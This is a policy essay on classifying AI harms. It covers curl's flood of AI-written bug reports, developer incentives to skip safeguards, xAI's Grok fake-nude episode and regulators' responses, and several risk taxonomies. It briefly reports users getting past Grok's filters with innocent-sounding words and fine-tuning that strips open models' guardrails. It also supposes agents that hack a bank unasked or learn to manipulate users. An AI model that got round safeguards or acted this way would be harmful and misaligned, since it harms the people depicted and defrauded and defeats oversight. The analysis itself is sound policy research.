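In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) examines what this spread means for the law and distinguishes three types of harm by whose interests suffer. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, here the people of colour who are subject to the system. Societal harm extends to people the system never scans, because it affects everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

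A single user who posts 20 million fake reviews could cause individual, collective and societal harm. One restaurant loses customers, many restaurants lose customers, and the public can no longer trust reviews. The loss of trust is a societal harm, but it is not a structural risk by Shah and colleagues' test, because the user could have prevented it by stopping. Smuha's example of targeted political manipulation is similar. A campaign that used AI to profile and manipulate millions of voters might also damage the democratic process for everyone else, but this would still be misuse by one organisation.

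Having many victims does make it less likely that anyone will challenge the harm. Smuha points out that EU law depends heavily on individuals bringing complaints, and she describes three reasons why they might not:

- They may not know about the harm or be able to prove what caused it, because AI systems are opaque (the knowledge gap problem).
- The harm to each of them may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge (the threshold problem).
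- They may have agreed to the practice in return for some benefit to themselves, although it also affects other people (the egocentrism problem).

If fake reviews cause 20 million diners to waste £2 each, the total loss is £40 million, but hardly anyone will go to court over £2. Smuha recommends borrowing from environmental law, which has the same problem with pollution. Her proposals include mandatory impact assessments, public monitoring, and a right to go to court without proving individual harm.

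These measures could also help when the harm comes from many users, none of whom is worth suing. Some of that harm may be legal. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, Lund argues that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society.

### The bug reports that overwhelmed curl

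A well-documented case of many small harms involves curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. From 2019, the project rewarded people who reported security vulnerabilities. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to curl's founder, Stenberg (2026). In earlier years, more than 15 per cent of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025, as AI-written reports poured in, the rate fell below 5 per cent. The project received seven submissions within one 16-hour period, according to ITPro's *Curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

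No single report did much damage, but each took time to check. According to LWN, a news site about free software, the project required people who sent reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans did not work well, because a banned user could open a new account the next day. The case is close to what Shah and colleagues' test describes, since changing one person's behaviour would have made almost no difference.

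At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards because, the project said, they gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The number of reports then fell substantially. This suggests that changing the incentive worked where bans had failed, but curl had moved its reporting to a different website at the same time, and Stenberg thought this might partly explain the fall. Other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, had not seen a similar increase in reports, so money alone cannot explain why curl suffered so much.

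Reporters who made up vulnerabilities in the hope of a reward deliberately abused the scheme. They meant to deceive the maintainers, though presumably not to exhaust them. Others were careless. Stenberg suspected that some of the poor reports came from people who believed AI's false claims and passed them on in good faith. These people count as misusers only if the definition of misuse includes negligence. Both kinds of report could create the same amount of work for the maintainers, and the figures do not show how many of each there were.

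The overload got worse after both problems had largely disappeared. Curl returned to its old reporting website in March 2026, still without rewards. By April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk submissions were no longer a problem and that 15 to 16 per cent of reports described real vulnerabilities. He believed, mainly from the wording of the reports, that almost every reporter now used AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Of every 100 reports in 2025, at least 95 were not confirmed vulnerabilities. With double the volume and a confirmation rate of 15.5 per cent, that becomes 169 out of 200, although more of these now identified an ordinary bug. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

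Hardly any of these later reporters misused AI. Unlike Parfit's torturers, who achieve nothing good, they found real problems and told the right people, and curl became safer as a result. But by late spring, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife expressed concern about his working hours for the first time. A ban on misuse would not have helped. He wanted a structural remedy, in which more of the companies that depend on curl would pay for developers to share the work.

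The maintainers could also protect themselves by refusing to look at the reports, as they did throughout July 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes that they felt relief within days. Shah and colleagues can hardly have meant "one person's behaviour" to include the victim's, because then the overload would not count as structural, and neither would any other harm that a victim could escape by giving up his work. The break may have moved some risk from the maintainers to curl's users, because vulnerabilities that people would have reported in July could have gone unfixed for longer. When it ended, Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but said he would be surprised if they had.

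## When developers gain by allowing harmful use

Curl's maintainers had to deal with reports that AI systems had made easy to write, while the companies selling those systems presumably lost nothing. When harm falls on third parties, preventing it can cost a developer more than allowing it.

A hypothetical developer sells an image model and is considering a safeguard against fake nudes. The safeguard would prevent $40 million a year of harm to the people in the pictures. It would also block some innocent requests, which would annoy some customers into leaving and cost the developer $5 million a year. The safeguard looks well worth having overall, but the developer compares the $5 million only with the part of the harm that it bears itself, through damages, fines or a worse reputation.

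| Share of the harm the developer bears | What the safeguard saves it | What the safeguard costs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 million | Omits the safeguard |
| 10 per cent | $4 million | $5 million | Omits the safeguard |
| 20 per cent | $8 million | $5 million | Adopts the safeguard |

If the developer bears 10 per cent of the $40 million of harm, it is $1 million better off without the $5 million safeguard, while the people in the pictures bear the other $36 million. This is true even if nobody at the company wants users to make fake nudes. The developer gains financially from adding the safeguard only if its share of the harm is above 12.5 per cent.

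Now suppose a rival sells a similar model with no safeguard. Customers who meet a refusal can switch, so the safeguard costs the developer $10 million instead of $5 million. Even if the developer bears 20 per cent of the harm, it would lose $10 million to save $8 million, so it omits the safeguard. The safeguard would save it money only if it bore more than 25 per cent of the harm.

If the rival faces the same figures, both companies would be better off under a rule requiring both to have the safeguard. Neither could then win customers by dropping it, so each would lose the original $5 million, which is less than the $8 million each pays for harm when neither has a safeguard. But without such a rule, a company that adds the safeguard first loses $10 million. Society also benefits less when users switch. If half of the people who want fake nudes move to the rival, the safeguard prevents only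 $20 million of harm, although the first developer's own bill for harm falls by as much as before.

These figures include only the loss of legitimate customers. If harmful users also bring in $2 million a year, the safeguard costs $7 million even without a rival, and the developer would adopt it only if it had to bear at least 17.5 per cent of the harm. The maker of a nudify app earns most of its revenue from harmful users, so an effective safeguard would eliminate nearly all of its business.

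### The trade-off for society and for the developer

Anderljung and Hazell call the conflict between stopping bad uses and hindering good ones the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They recommend judging a restriction by two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how much the restriction reduces each of them. (Their verbal definition puts legitimate use on top and their equation puts misuse on top. Only the equation gives a better-aimed restriction a higher score.)

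Suppose that legitimate use of the invented image model is worth $500 million a year and misuse does $50 million of harm, so the Value Ratio is 0.1. The safeguard removes 80 per cent of the harm and 1 per cent of the legitimate use, so the Targetedness Ratio is 80. Multiplying the two gives 8, which is the $40 million of harm prevented divided by the $5 million of use lost. For a developer that bears 10 per cent of the harm, the safeguard prevents only $4 million of harm, and the result falls to 0.8. The safeguard is therefore well worth installing for society but slightly unprofitable for the developer.

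The ratio for society is probably lower than 8, because the $5 million is only the developer's loss. If customers also lose $10 million worth of innocent pictures, the ratio falls to about 2.7. Anderljung and Hazell expected filters on image prompts to block innocent phrases such as "breast stroke" while missing "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid", and thought the filters would most likely flag many more innocent requests than harmful ones. They preferred measures that leave legitimate users alone, such as invisible watermarks that help a platform recognise AI-generated pictures.

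A law can also change the developer's share of the harm. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50. If a thief spends $1,000 on a stolen card, the cardholder bears at most $50 of the loss. Others in the payment system bear the rest, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security.

### Kilian's antecedent structural causes

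Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls pressures like the rival's cheaper product antecedent structural causes, because they exist before the accident or misuse and make it more likely. One example is a developer that releases an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly, because of an economic or geopolitical race. He separates these causes from antecedent AI system causes, where the technology itself creates the opportunity, as when somebody uses an AI system to design a biological weapon. He also has a category for feedback loops, and admits that deciding which cause came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

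Kilian's main example of an antecedent structural cause is the norm among many software developers of publishing their work so that others can use and improve it. Some AI companies follow this norm by releasing their models' code and weights. Kilian cites research showing that basic fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, can remove all of an open model's safety guardrails. The developer can't withdraw a dangerous version or send out a security update.

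In the invented example, if the model were released openly and most harmful users could strip out the safeguard, it might prevent $4 million of harm instead of $40 million. A developer that bore 20 per cent of the harm would then save $800,000 by adopting the safeguard, far less than it costs. The developer would have this incentive to leave it out even if it had published the weights out of principle and earned nothing from the fake nudes.

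Kilian accepts that the principle has some merit. He reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, argued that controlling who gets AI models concentrates power in a few hands, and he calls such concerns valid. He also describes openness as a spectrum and objects mainly to the unrestricted release of the most capable general-purpose models. He notes that other developers release their models more cautiously. A norm can therefore be a cause of misuse even when companies are free not to follow it.

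### Grok and the "Edit Image" button

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI gave users of the social network X a button for editing pictures with its chatbot, Grok, including pictures that other people had posted. Users could also ask Grok's own account on X to edit a picture, and its replies in public threads were public by default. Since July, both the chatbot and the account had used an image model that preserved people's faces better than its predecessor did.

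This chronology comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. Within days of the launch, people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children they had found on X. The companies told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "floss", and that xAI began investigating on 28 December.

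The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which more than 23,000 showed children. News reports put the figure at 1.8 million for roughly the same period. The Commissioner took no position on the exact number. X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, but that count is little help in estimating the total. xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images in its standalone app.

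X first limited Grok's image editing to paying users, on 9 January, according to coverage linked from *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* (Mullick, 2026). *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (Crowell & Moring) quotes critics who accused X of "monetizing abuse". Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship". X then announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but only in places where such edits were illegal. On the morning of 15 January, people could reportedly still make these pictures in the UK, France and Belgium, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters also found Grok continued to produce sexualised images even when users said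 the subjects had not consented.

Regulators in several places opened investigations, with different powers and at different speeds.

| Regulator | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Whether X and xAI had consent to use people's images, and whether the use was appropriate | Found against both companies in June 2026, and considered the matter unresolved |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Whether X had protected people from illegal content | No provisional finding announced by October 2026 |
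| European Commission | Whether X had met its duties under the Digital Services Act | Investigation still open in early December 2026 |

Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of how British law treated chatbots. Ofcom reported that by October the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had restricted that service too, blocking users from generating images of real people in revealing clothing and stopping people with UK internet addresses from using it for pornography.

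In Canada, xAI and X argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". They said the user who typed the request was the one who had collected and used the victim's personal information, and had done so for personal or artistic purposes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed. It reasoned that although users supplied the prompts and pictures, the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business, so they had to make sure that the people in the pictures had consented.

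The Commissioner recommended suspending the image generator until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, they refused but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits. They maintained that they were taking all reasonable steps and that such images had no place on their platforms. The Commissioner recognised that they had added several layers of safeguards but was not convinced these worked. He had no power to fine the companies or order them to do anything.

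### What xAI wanted and what it allowed

The pictures broke the companies' policies, so they count as misuse even under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires the user to act against the developer's intent. But a developer loses almost nothing by writing a ban, and it can lose customers if it enforces one. If we infer the developer's intent from its written rules alone, a developer can turn harmful use it permits into misuse by adding a sentence to its terms of service.

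xAI seems to have given the risk little attention. It did not complete a privacy assessment of the image tool until March 2026, eight months after the launch, according to Mondaq's *What The OPC’s Grok Decision Means For Your Organization*. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users, according to internal documents obtained by the Washington Post.

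Vergnolle concludes that the safeguards "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The evidence that safeguards were missing is better than the evidence for why. BetaKit reports that Musk and xAI positioned Grok as more permissive than competing models, which shows what kind of product they wanted to sell, but not that they expected to gain from sexualised pictures of people who had not consented. Vergnolle also links to a Le Monde article reporting that French prosecutors suspected, but had not established, that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value.

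A company can also neglect a safeguard without working out what it would cost. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations building AI may drift towards failure through their internal dynamics, without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety process. X partly fits this description, since it produced the assessments and still rated the risk as low. It fits less well where its reports omit Grok altogether. Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok, and such a large omission could be careless or deliberate.

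The companies' refusal to suspend the tool is better evidence of what they were willing to accept, because by June they knew what users had done with it. Keeping it running meant accepting some risk that users would do it again. The companies would reply that their new safeguards had reduced that risk enough. The regulator they refused could not fine them, which is at least consistent with the invented example.

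### Could xAI have acted otherwise?

The non-profit AI Forensics found that over half of the Grok images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the figure was close to 10 per cent. The fall came after X restricted image editing to paying users and around the time it took further measures. Bad publicity may also have put some users off, so the figures don't show how much each change achieved. But they suggest that the company had a good deal of control over what its product did.

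That makes the episode a poor example of structural risk under Shah and colleagues' test, because better safety controls on one system could have prevented most of the harm. xAI could have tested the button before releasing it, or limited it to pictures that users had posted themselves. The misuse was also easy to foresee. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell warned that people might use image models to remove clothing from existing photographs.

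Competition is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because xAI's competitors faced the same market and had stricter rules. Their strictness may have made permissiveness more profitable, since anyone they turned away was a potential customer for Grok. This could explain why a company chose to be permissive, but it doesn't show that the company had no choice. The same is true of the pressure on the Uber engineers who disabled their car's emergency brake. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell call it "willful indifference" when developers knowingly allow such side effects. Carro and Lagnado's participants saw such a developer as a major cause of the harm.

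If xAI had never released the button, the people in these particular pictures would have been spared, but the general level of harm might have changed little, because nudify apps would still have been cheap and easy to find. xAI and its users were both at fault, but if one company doesn't offer such a tool, another can profit by doing so.

### A customer that wants fewer restrictions

A single large customer can also make a safeguard expensive. In early 2026, Anthropic would not allow the US Department of Defense to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted terms that permitted any lawful use.

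Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a public statement that February why he would not give up the two restrictions. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and thought current models too unreliable to operate weapons without human involvement. The department said it had no interest in doing either, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's other business with military contractors, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement included similar limits.

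The department argued that the law should decide what the military could use AI for, and Anthropic argued that its own rules should apply as well. If Anthropic had agreed to any lawful use, a legal but harmful surveillance programme would have become permitted harmful use, and could have counted as misuse only on ethical grounds.

Anthropic kept its restrictions despite considerable harm to itself, which is further evidence that developers can act against their incentives. The parties' stated reasons are enough to explain the dispute, though Anthropic may also have valued its reputation for caution, and the department may have wanted to make an example of a supplier that had defied it.

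### Misuse that a developer should foresee

European product law requires developers to plan for some misuse. Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly its developer, to assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse, and to take measures against them.

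Like Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, the Act's definition depends on what the developer intended, but under the Act a developer can't escape responsibility just by showing that a user ignored the intended purpose. The Act's definition also doesn't depend on the user's intent. Careless and malicious users both behave in foreseeable ways, so the reckless trader who repeats pub gossip could be a foreseeable misuser, even though most definitions of misuse exclude him.

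Article 9 does not yet apply, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as education, employment and border control, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they begin on 2 August 2028, the date proposed in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Even then, a general-purpose image generator such as Grok would not normally count as high-risk.

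A ban introduced by the same amending regulation does cover image generators, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits companies from selling AI systems for the purpose of making sexual images of people without their consent, such as nudify apps. It also prohibits them from selling systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such images, even if they never intended the systems to make them. These measures must take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse and correct any misuse that the provider observes or hears about (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

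The ban also covers "deployers" who use a system to make these images, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore isn't a deployer. The ban applies to the company that made the app, though other laws may punish the pupil.

### Should the user answer for it?

The most natural objection is that the user chose to do harm. The developer supplied a tool that thousands of other people used without making undressed images of anyone. British law already treats the user as responsible. Ofcom notes that it was a crime to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI, and that since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create or request such an image.

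The user also knows things the developer doesn't. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. That person might be a criminal or a security professional testing an employer's defences. Society usually deals with this kind of uncertainty by letting people act and punishing those who do harm, because the police and courts can then consider what happened. A developer designing a safeguard has to decide in advance what to block, and will sometimes stop the wrong person.

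Making developers pay for harm can lead them to block too many uses. Suppose the safeguard in the invented example still costs the developer $5 million, but also prevents its customers from doing $50 million worth of lawful work. Society would then lose $55 million to prevent $40 million of harm. A developer that bore 20 per cent of the harm would adopt the safeguard anyway, because it would spend $5 million to avoid paying $8 million, and its customers would bear the other $50 million.

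Punishing users could make a good safeguard unnecessary. If the threat of prosecution deterred nine in ten of the people who wanted fake nudes, the safeguard would prevent only $4 million of harm. Even a developer that paid for all the harm would then lose money by spending $5 million on the safeguard.

This argument is sound if prosecutions deter that many people, but the Grok case suggests that they often won't. Sharing many of these images was already illegal in Britain, and users around the world made perhaps millions of them in less than two weeks. Investigators would struggle to find so many people, some of whom were anonymous or lived in countries where the pictures were legal. The developer, a single company, could change the product for all of them at once.

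Holding the developer responsible need not excuse the user. In *Operational Agency* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map how developers, deployers and users each contributed to a harm and divide the fault among them. They focus mainly on AI agents, whose autonomy can shield everyone involved from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents cannot be sued, and the user can say that his request was innocent. The developer can cite *Sony*, a 1984 US Supreme Court decision, to argue that its product has substantial lawful uses.

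Mukherjee and Chang would have courts treat how the system worked as evidence about the people behind it. Its goals could indicate what those people intended, its ability to predict consequences could indicate what they might have foreseen, and its safety architecture could indicate how much care they took. In the Grok case, a court could compare xAI's safeguards with those other image generators had when the button appeared, and then consider separately what each user had asked for.

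A court that divided fault this way might assign 80 per cent to the user who requested a fake nude and 20 per cent to the developer. In the invented example where the developer has no rival, 20 per cent is enough to make it adopt the safeguard, even though the user still bears most of the blame.

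## Other ways of sorting the same harms

A court can divide the fault for a fake nude between the user and the developer, but a taxonomy with three separate categories has to put the picture in just one. Other taxonomies give each risk several codes, or sort risks by who is accountable for building the system or by immediate cause.

### Three codes for every risk

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 earlier classifications. It sorts them once by the kind of harm and once by how the harm comes about. For the second, a coder recorded who causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and when it arises. The coder found enough information for this in 1,480 of the descriptions.

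| Code | First option | Second option | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A human decision or action causes the risk (38 per cent) | An AI system's decision or action causes it (42 per cent) | It arises from interaction between the two, or the cause is unclear (20 per cent) |
| Intent | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (35 per cent) | It is an unexpected outcome (35 per cent) | The intent is unclear (30 per cent) |
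| Timing | Before deployment (13 per cent) | After deployment (62 per cent) | Both, or no clear time (25 per cent) |

Coders chose exactly one option in each row. They followed the wording of the original document and did not guess at what its authors meant. If a risk fitted two options, they chose "other", which they also used when a document was vague. This is a drawback for anyone studying user-directed harm, which often involves decisions by both a person and an AI system, because a risk for which both are clearly responsible gets the same code as one that was described vaguely.

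The most common combination was risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment, at 18 per cent of the coded risks. Risks that AI causes unintentionally after deployment came next, at 14 per cent. These roughly match misuse and accidents in the old two-way division, and together they make up only about a third of the total. The shares reflect what people have written about, and a risk listed in ten documents can count ten times, so they don't show how often each kind of harm happens.

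"Intentional" is broader here than in most definitions of misuse, because it includes outcomes that are expected but not wanted. If a boiler repairer lies about a rival's gas licence to make his own firm look safe, he expects the rival to lose work, so the harm is intentional even if he has nothing against the rival. The case is harder to code if he repeats pub gossip that he suspects is false, because he doesn't fully expect the harm but would hardly be surprised by it.

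The codes don't distinguish users from developers or record incentives, and both matter for user-directed harm. "Human" covers developers who choose poor training data or design a system to do harm, as well as people who use a system improperly. Competition between developers appears only in the other sorting, by kind of harm, under socioeconomic and environmental harm. Fraud and humiliating sexual images come under malicious actors and misuse. Slattery and colleagues accept that these areas overlap, but they put each risk in the single most relevant one. If a developer skips a safeguard to beat a rival and a user then makes a fake nude, a single entry for the whole episode would have to leave out either the competition or the image.

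### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Slattery and colleagues adapted their codes from an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Critch and Russell had criticised that taxonomy in *TASRA* (2023) for presuming that the creators of an AI system share one intention. When several systems built for different purposes cause harm together, there may be no shared intention.

Their own taxonomy is a decision tree, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every way a system can fail. It applies to harm on the scale of a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. The analyst answers up to five questions and stops at the first "no":

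1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the AI? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes.
2. Did the creators expect the AI to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was bigger than expected. A company might generate hate speech to test a moderation tool, for example, and then accidentally leak it.
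3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was worse than expected. An email assistant might learn that nervous users accept more of its suggestions, and gradually make people distrust each other.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, this is willful indifference.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, this is criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is state weaponisation.

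Willful indifference means that the creators expect a substantial risk and allow it as a side effect of something else they want, such as profit or influence. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a fictional technology company that uses an automated system to test changes to its product. The system discovers that the company gains users when existing users cause each other problems that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the product benefits people, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them gets an outside organisation to audit the company. The auditors cannot work out what the testing system is doing, and no law requires the company to make it intelligible, so they find no fault and the company continues as before.

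Under the *Model Penal Code*, such a company would be acting knowingly or recklessly, depending on how certain it was of the harm. The category therefore covers much permitted harmful use, which can fall outside all four of DeepMind's risk areas. The maker of a nudify app, for example, may care only about subscription fees but must know what happens to the people in the pictures.

The third question can lead to a milder judgment of a developer that never examines a risk, because that developer may honestly not expect the harm. For example, xAI had not completed a privacy assessment of Grok's image tool when users began to abuse it. If nobody there had thought about the danger, the harm in December 2025 would count as worse than expected, which is a milder description than if the company had assessed the risk and gone ahead anyway. xAI could not have used that excuse after early January, because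 by then it knew what users were doing. To counter indifference, Critch and Russell propose outside scrutiny through professional codes, regulators, and AI systems that people can interpret, so that creators find it harder to "look the other way".

The tree has no separate branch for users. If criminals use a system whose makers meant no harm, the tree's questions place the result in one of the categories for unexpected harm, or in willful indifference. Yet Critch and Russell's discussion of criminal weaponisation is about AI that "falls into the hands of people looking to cause trouble", such as delivery drone software that somebody adapts to carry explosives. The discussion could fit the tree if whoever adapts the software counts as the creator of a new system. This works for the drone, but it would be a stretch to say that a fraudster creates a new system by typing a request into a chatbot.

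### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, keep a category for harmful users and divide the rest differently.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
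| Organisational risks | Accidental | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI system | Technical research on how to control AI |

This is close to the three-way split, but it divides accidents in two. A laboratory that leaks a dangerous model by mistake has had an organisational accident. An AI system that pursues a badly chosen objective to an extreme has gone rogue, even if everyone followed procedure. The division is useful for classifying harms from AI agents because it separates a company's carelessness from a system that has learned to do the wrong thing.

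Hendrycks and colleagues also mention recklessness under malicious use, and say it could be as dangerous as malice. In their example, a research team publishes an AI system with biological capabilities, hoping to speed up research and save lives, but somebody could repurpose it to develop a bioweapon. If many groups could publish such a system, the least cautious group decides for everyone whether it is released. The developers are the reckless ones in this example, and their decision makes another person's malicious use possible. A reckless user, such as the trader who repeats a rumour, still has no obvious place.

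Sorting by immediate cause brings back a problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in 2019. Suppose competition leads a company to spend less on security, a terrorist group steals its model, and the group uses the model in an attack. The first three sources all contributed, but an analyst who records only the last step, malicious use, will overlook the race and the poor security. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this in their own discussion by listing theft by malicious actors among the organisational risks.

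### Five cases under four schemes

The five cases below come from earlier sections. Their placements are inferences from each scheme's definitions, because no author classifies these cases, though every author discusses something like the first. The column for the three-way split uses Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definitions.

| Case | Accident, misuse and structure | Slattery and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks and colleagues |
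|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user orders an agent to hack a bank | One: misuse | One: human, intentional, after deployment | None for a single crime; several if such crimes are widespread | One: malicious use |
| A user asks an agent for money, and it decides to hack a bank | One: accident | Several: AI and after deployment, but intentional or unintentional | None for a single crime; several if such crimes are widespread | One: rogue AI |
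| A chatbot helps with a fraud although its developer trained it to refuse | Several: misuse, and accident if the developer's intention counts | Several: human and intentional for the fraud, AI and unintentional for the failed refusal | None for a single fraud; several if such frauds are widespread | Several: malicious use, and organisational risk if the safety work was poor |
| A million people, using ten AI systems, post 20 fake reviews each | Several: misuse by each user, structural overall | One: human, intentional, after deployment | One: diffusion of responsibility | One: malicious use |
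| The maker of a nudify app lets users make fake nudes of classmates | Several: misuse, and structural if other apps would replace this one | One: human, intentional, after deployment | None for a single picture; one if they are widespread: willful indifference | Several: malicious use, and AI race if competition discourages safeguards |

Where Critch and Russell's column has "several", the category depends on what the developer expected. The same bank robbery could be classed as "worse than expected" if the developer had never imagined it, or as "willful indifference" if the developer had read in its own test results that it could happen.

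In the second case, Slattery and colleagues' codes depend on whose goal the coder considers, because the agent presumably expected to take the money but the user did not expect a robbery. In the third case, the code depends on how the event is described. A coder who read that the user and the chatbot were both at fault would choose "other" for the entity.

Slattery and colleagues' codes are identical for the first, fourth and fifth cases, but these cases call for very different responses. The police could arrest the person who ordered the hacking but not a million reviewers, and the obvious target in the nudify case is the app's maker. The codes are accurate in all three cases, but they leave out the number of users and the developer's decision.

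The accident, misuse and structural taxonomy puts every row in at least one category, and none of the alternatives clearly does better. It puts three rows in two categories, which is a problem only for someone who needs exactly one category per row.

### What a classification is for

Critch and Russell point out that a taxonomy can cover every harm and still be useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. People also classify harms to assign blame, count incidents, or divide up research, and a scheme that suits one of these purposes can be poor for another.

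Someone choosing safeguards needs to know who could prevent the harm and how quickly they would have to act. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists "Misuse and Criminal Risks" and "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" as two of its five risk areas, but its recommended responses depend on how fast a harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it. It recommends prompt containment for frequent harms that spread rapidly, monitoring for effects that build up slowly, and tests before deployment for harms that are hard to reverse. By this reasoning, a website should take down a fake nude equally fast whether a pupil made it out of malice or as a joke.

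The difference between the two pupils matters a great deal for blame. An investigator needs to know what each person wanted, knew or should have known, so the law's grades of fault are more useful here than any of the four schemes. The code "human, intentional", for example, doesn't identify which human it refers to. Critch and Russell come closest for developers, because their questions are about what the creators expected and intended.

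To count incidents, people have to agree on what a single incident is, and each incident should get one code. A million users who post 20 fake reviews each could be counted as one incident or a million, and the choice could determine whether misuse looks rare or common.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes Slattery and colleagues' codes among its taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview* applies the codes to that database with the help of a language model. It classifies about half of reported incidents as intentional and only 2 per cent as arising before deployment, compared with 35 and 13 per cent in the documents that Slattery and colleagues collected. The largest group of incidents involved malicious actors, and the vast majority of those were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. But people choose which incidents to report, and a convincing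 deepfake of a politician is more likely to reach the database than a trader's careless advertisement. The figures may therefore greatly understate how common harm by reckless users is.

Categories can also divide researchers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model rate how much each of 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. They warn that dividing the work cleanly, with one group handling fairness and the other alignment, lets problems that belong to both go unaddressed.

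The figure probably overstates the problem, because a specialised paper on biased lending may have no reason to discuss alignment. The study also concerns the division between safety and ethics, not the one between accidents and misuse. But its warning also applies to user-directed harm. If one team studies malicious users and another studies systems that misbehave, either could assume that the other is studying cases where an agent commits a crime for a careless user.

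### How consistently people apply the labels

If two people classify the same incident differently, a count of incidents partly measures who did the counting. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

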